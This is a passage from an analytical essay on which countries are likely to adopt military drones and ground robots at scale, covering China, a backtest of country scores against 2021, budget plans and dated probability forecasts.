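Seven of the nine countries get the same score for permission, so that score can hardly affect their order. Permission matters more for the order of tasks within a country.

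### China has the machines but little need

China's experience suggests that a strong drone industry is not enough to bring about mass military use. Chinese companies make most of the world's small commercial drones, and Chinese exports gave many states their first armed drones. Yet China is not well ahead of Ukraine in using them, even though Ukraine buys many of its drone parts from Chinese suppliers. China appears to have less need for them, with about two million soldiers, no known shortage of recruits and no major war since it invaded Vietnam in 1979.

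The public evidence about China comes mostly from parades, trade shows and exercises. These can show that a machine exists, and sometimes that a unit has it, but they are poor evidence of routine use. For example, a large parade in Beijing in September 2025 included unmanned aircraft, submarines and ground vehicles, but it did not show how often ordinary units train with them or which decisions are left to software.

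China's births have fallen faster than those of almost any other large country, but they started from such a high level, and the army recruits such a small part of each cohort, that it can fill its ranks for decades. It is harder to judge whether falling births make China more averse to casualties. Many Chinese soldiers are only children, and some analysts expect their parents to tolerate few losses. After the fighting with Indian troops in June 2020, the government took eight months to announce its four dead. It may have feared the public reaction or wanted to avoid pressure to retaliate.

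A war over Taiwan would probably push China to delegate decisions to autonomous systems first at sea and in the air. Its drones would have to cross more than 100 kilometres of water under jamming and find ships that had moved since launch. The Communist Party's insistence on controlling its armed forces discourages such delegation, because a commander in Beijing cannot call back a drone without a communications link. China's industry also gives it influence over adoption elsewhere. If it stopped exporting motors, batteries and cameras, both Ukraine and Russia would have trouble replacing their drones.

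### Testing the scores on 2021

The simplest way to use the scores is to add them up and expect the countries with the highest totals to adopt first. One way to test this is to score the same countries as of January 2021, using births between 2000 and 2020 for the demographic rule. The totals can then be compared with which countries' forces had small drones or ground robots in mass use by the end of 2026. This test excludes large aircraft such as the Reaper, which the United States was already using heavily.

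| Country | Casualty aversion | Shortage | Decline | Threat | Supply | Permission | Total | Mass use by 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 12 | No |
| Taiwan | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 12 | No |
| Japan | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 11 | No |
| United States | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 11 | No |
| Israel | 3 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 10 | Yes |
| Ukraine | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 9 | Yes |
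| Singapore | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 9 | No |
| China | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 9 | No |
| Russia | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 7 | Yes |

The totals predict mass use worse than chance. Pairing each of the three countries that reached mass use with each of the six that did not gives 18 pairs. The country that reached mass use has the higher total in only two pairs, ties in two and has the lower total in 14. Hindsight should have helped, since anyone who fills in the table today knows which countries reached mass use. Small changes to the scores wouldn't make the totals accurate, because Russia is five points behind South Korea.

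South Korea is the clearest case of deployment falling short of expectations. *South Korea to deploy rail-mounted robot, AI-based surveillance systems* (Dominguez and Cazalet) describes how the country's procurement agency bought a rail-mounted robot and an AI system for the border through an earlier fast-track programme. Yet 22,000 soldiers still guarded the border in 2026. The United States also fell short. In 2023 the Pentagon announced Replicator, a programme to field huge numbers of expendable drones against China, but it stalled for lack of steady money and a permanent home. The Pentagon dissolved it in late 2025, according to Defense One's *The Pentagon’s $54 billion bet on autonomous warfare* (2026).

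Washington Monthly (2026) reports that Ukraine made a few thousand aerial drones in 2022 and more than 7 million this year.

### Why a war outweighs the slow conditions

All three countries that reached mass use had fought a large war in the meantime, but raising their threat scores to 3 hardly improves the test. The totals are then right for four pairs, tied for four and still wrong for ten, because a war adds at most two points while a steep fall in births adds three.

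Adding the scores is a mistake because the cost formula multiplies the risk of losing a soldier by the value the state places on that loss, and a war can raise the risk a thousandfold. For a soldier who costs $3,000 a month and whose loss the state values at $500,000, the expected monthly loss is $25 at a peacetime risk of 0.005% a month and $25,000 at a wartime risk of 5%. If demographic decline doubled the soldier's monthly cost, it would add $3,000, about an eighth of what the war adds. It would also take twenty years to do so, while a war could raise the expected loss as soon as next month.

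A better rule would put countries in a large war first and rank the rest by threat multiplied by the supply of machines, because a threatened country cannot adopt machines it doesn't have. For December 2026, this rule puts Ukraine, Russia and Israel first because they are in large wars, followed by South Korea and Taiwan (4 points each), the United States and China (3 each), and Japan and Singapore (2 each).

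This rule gets all 18 pairs right, but only with knowledge of wars that few people expected in January 2021. Without that knowledge, multiplying threat by supply gets six pairs right, all because of Israel, ties in three and gets nine wrong. There is also no evidence for its ranking of the six countries at peace, because the test treats their outcomes as the same.

Forecasts for a country at peace therefore need two branches. Suppose there is an 8% chance that Taiwan will be fighting a large war at some point before the end of 2030. Suppose also that the chance of mass use of small drones by then is 90% if there is a war and 20% if there is none. The overall chance is

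0.08 × 0.90 + 0.92 × 0.20 ≈ 26%.

The war branch is unlikely but contributes more than a quarter of the total. For a country with a weaker drone programme, it would contribute most of the total.

### Plans and forecasts published in 2026

Procurement plans are a poor guide to what countries at peace will have. In the largest plan, the Pentagon asked for $54.6 billion for its Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, up from $225.9 million the year before, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026). The Congressional Research Service notes that the Pentagon wanted nearly all the money for its "Drone Dominance" initiative to come through reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass budget measures by a simple majority.

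That money now looks unlikely. Beinart (2026) reports in *Coons* that Senator Chris Coons, the top Democrat on the Senate's defence spending subcommittee, said in November that Congress was "out of time" for reconciliation. The House spending bill gives the group $1 billion, according to the House Appropriations Committee, less than 2% of the request. That $1 billion may be the only part the Pentagon requested through the ordinary budget, which would explain why its plan appears as both $53.6 billion and $54.6 billion.

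The Senate may be more generous. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* recommends more money for drones and several other priorities, and warns against relying on "one-time infusions of cash alone". Replicator's lack of consistent funding supports that warning. Factories that make cheap drones need orders every year because the military is expected to use the drones up.

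South Korea's defence ministry has also cut its goal of 110,000 drones by 2029 to about 60,000, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *SKorea Says to Train 500,000 'Drone Warriors' to Counter NKorea*. After adding about 11,000 this year, it would need about 16,000 a year to meet the new goal, half the rate needed for the original one. 송 reports that the military also wants to field K-LUCAS, a long-range attack drone, before 2030. It would strike distant targets and air defences, so it would not replace guards or drivers.

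The border plan is also uncertain because the military's data centres lack room for the graphics processors it wants. The two main centres have room for 249 and 480, according to The Asia Business Daily. Even if both were full, they would hold about 1.5% of the 50,000 that the military wants. The army is also restoring guard posts that it demolished under a 2018 agreement with North Korea. According to The Asia Business Daily's *Accelerated Restoration of Demolished GPs*, the army plans to equip them with remote weapon stations and drones. Staffing these posts could take up some of the soldiers whom the sensors free.

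Ukraine's plan to buy 50,000 ground robots is more credible because the army already uses them every day, but whether it meets the target may depend on whether officials count the robots that brigades buy directly. State contracts alone were well short of the necessary pace in July. Shmyryov told Asia Times that he expected the total to exceed the target once it included the brigades' purchases.

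Soldiers and analysts mostly forecast how many infantry the robots can replace. George Barros of the Institute for the Study of War, like RAND, expects robots to support infantry rather than replace them. He told Asia Times that someone still has to reload an armed robot by hand. Trybushna said there are few combat robots because armies have not yet worked out standard tactics for using them in large numbers.

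Forecasts such as Biletskyi's are hard to check. Asia Times reports his view that robots could eventually replace up to a third of soldiers along the front, but he gives no date. He also made a forecast for the end of 2026, but it is worded as "up to", so almost any outcome would be consistent with it.

### Dated forecasts

The probabilities below are the author's judgement. Each forecast has a date and a test so readers can check whether it came true.

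| Forecast | Date | Probability | How to settle it |
|---|---|---|---|
| One operator in Ukraine routinely supervises at least three moving ground robots | End of 2027 | 40% | The Defence Ministry or three brigades report it as normal practice |
| The same | End of 2028 | 65% | The same |
| Ukrainian ground robots complete 60,000 missions in one month | End of 2027 | 45% | Monthly totals from Delta |
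| Ukraine routinely intercepts drones without a person approving each shot | End of 2027 | 65% | A statement from the ministry or a corps |
| Congress gives the autonomous warfare group at least $10 billion for fiscal 2027 | September 2027 | 15% | Enacted laws |
| Investigators find that a Russian weapon chose human targets without an operator's approval | End of 2028 | 35% | A published study of recovered hardware or software |
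| South Korea has fewer than 17,000 border guards | End of 2030 | 35% | Defence ministry figures |
| South Korea has 6,000 border guards or fewer | End of 2040 | 45% | Defence ministry figures |
| Taiwan has small drones in mass use | End of 2030 | 25% | The ministry reports weekly use in most combat battalions |
| Any of the six countries now at peace has ten ground robots per 1,000 active soldiers without first fighting a large war | End of 2030 | 20% | Official inventories |

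The first forecast depends on three things. There is perhaps a 70% chance that the front will remain active through most of 2027, an 80% chance that the driving software will be good enough and widely installed if it does, and a 75% chance that somebody will then report the practice clearly enough to check. Multiplying these gives

0.70 × 0.80 × 0.75 = 42%.

A reader who thinks the war will end sooner can change the first number without changing the others. The software has the highest chance of the three because it already lets one pilot manage several aerial drones.

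The forecast of 60,000 missions assumes slower growth than Ukraine has had. Missions rose by 13% in September and 10% in October. Growth of 5% a month from October's 31,398 would bring the monthly total to about 62,000 in December 2027. A ceasefire or a shortage of trained operators would prevent that.

If South Korea cuts its border guards at an even pace towards its 2040 target, about 17,000 will remain at the end of 2030. The probability of reaching that level by then is below one half because the computing power is missing and every reduction needs a review first. By 2040 the military will have far fewer conscripts and may have to cut the guards whether or not the sensors work.

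The table has no forecast on what Chinese forces delegate to software, because no public source could settle it.

Over the next few years, countries will probably differ in which tasks they first delegate to autonomous systems. Ukraine has the most reason to automate interception and supply routes. Israel will probably extend its automatic defences to more vehicles, and Russia is the most likely to let attack drones find their own targets. South Korea will probably begin with border sensors, and Japan and Singapore with patrols at sea. Taiwan needs drones that can hit ships despite jamming. The United States will probably begin with the defence of ships and bases, where its rules already allow machines to fire.

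### If AI makes capability cheap everywhere

Rapid progress in AI could change this order. If any army could soon download software that drives, recognises targets and coordinates groups of machines, engineering skill would matter much less, and who adopts first would depend on need and permission. The United States is already testing such abilities. Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon tests pack hunting with autonomous war robots* describes an experiment by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, in which four ground vehicles detected, tracked and engaged simulated threats.

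The cost formula supports much of this objection, because software that did all the work of a machine's operators would save all their labour. Four border guards at $3,000 a month each cost $12,000 a month, so an army at peace would save money with any system that did their work for less. Cheap AI would therefore make demographic decline a much stronger cause of adoption than it has been, and South Korea, Taiwan and Japan would move up the list of likely early deployers.

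Permission would also matter more. Japan needs the labour as much as South Korea does but has stricter limits on weapons. It might therefore automate supply and patrols first and leave lethal tasks to people for longer.

Some obstacles would remain even if the software were free. A Ukrainian army spokesperson quoted by Small Wars Journal complained that ground robots never have enough battery life or ammunition. Bendett told Asia Times that poor communications had held back Russia's use of ground robots. A former Ukrainian company commander said that large-scale use of robots requires mesh networks, in which machines relay signals for one another. Armies must buy, install and protect this equipment, which usually takes longer than updating software.

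AI could also help design better batteries and factories, so these obstacles may not last. Fourteen years is a long time at the present pace of progress, so the forecast for South Korea's border in 2040 is little better than a guess. The last forecast in the table is the best early test of the objection. If a country at peace reaches ten ground robots per 1,000 soldiers by 2030, cheap capability will have led to adoption on a scale that previously took a war.

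### Nine countries and many possible rules

Scores for so few countries can be made to fit almost any history. There are 84 ways to choose three countries out of nine, so a rule with no predictive value would have a 1 in 84 chance of picking exactly the three that reached mass use. That sounds convincing until one counts the rules that a researcher could try. With six columns, there are 63 different sets of columns to add up. If these rules were independent of one another, the chance that at least one would pick the right three by luck would be

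1 − (83/84)^63 ≈ 53%.

The rules overlap, so the true chance is lower, but a researcher can also raise it by changing the weights, multiplying columns or adjusting a doubtful score. The rule that ranks countries at war above the others came from looking at the results, so its perfect score on the 2021 test is not evidence that it will work again. The rule does have a basis in the cost formula, and Russia's increased use of drones after 2022 supports it.

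Only new cases can test the rule properly. India, Türkiye and Poland are not in the table, so a researcher could score them now and check them in 2031 without changing the rule. If several countries at peace reach mass use before then, the rule is wrong. It would be even stronger evidence against the rule if another country went to war and still had few drones or ground robots two years later, despite being able to buy them.
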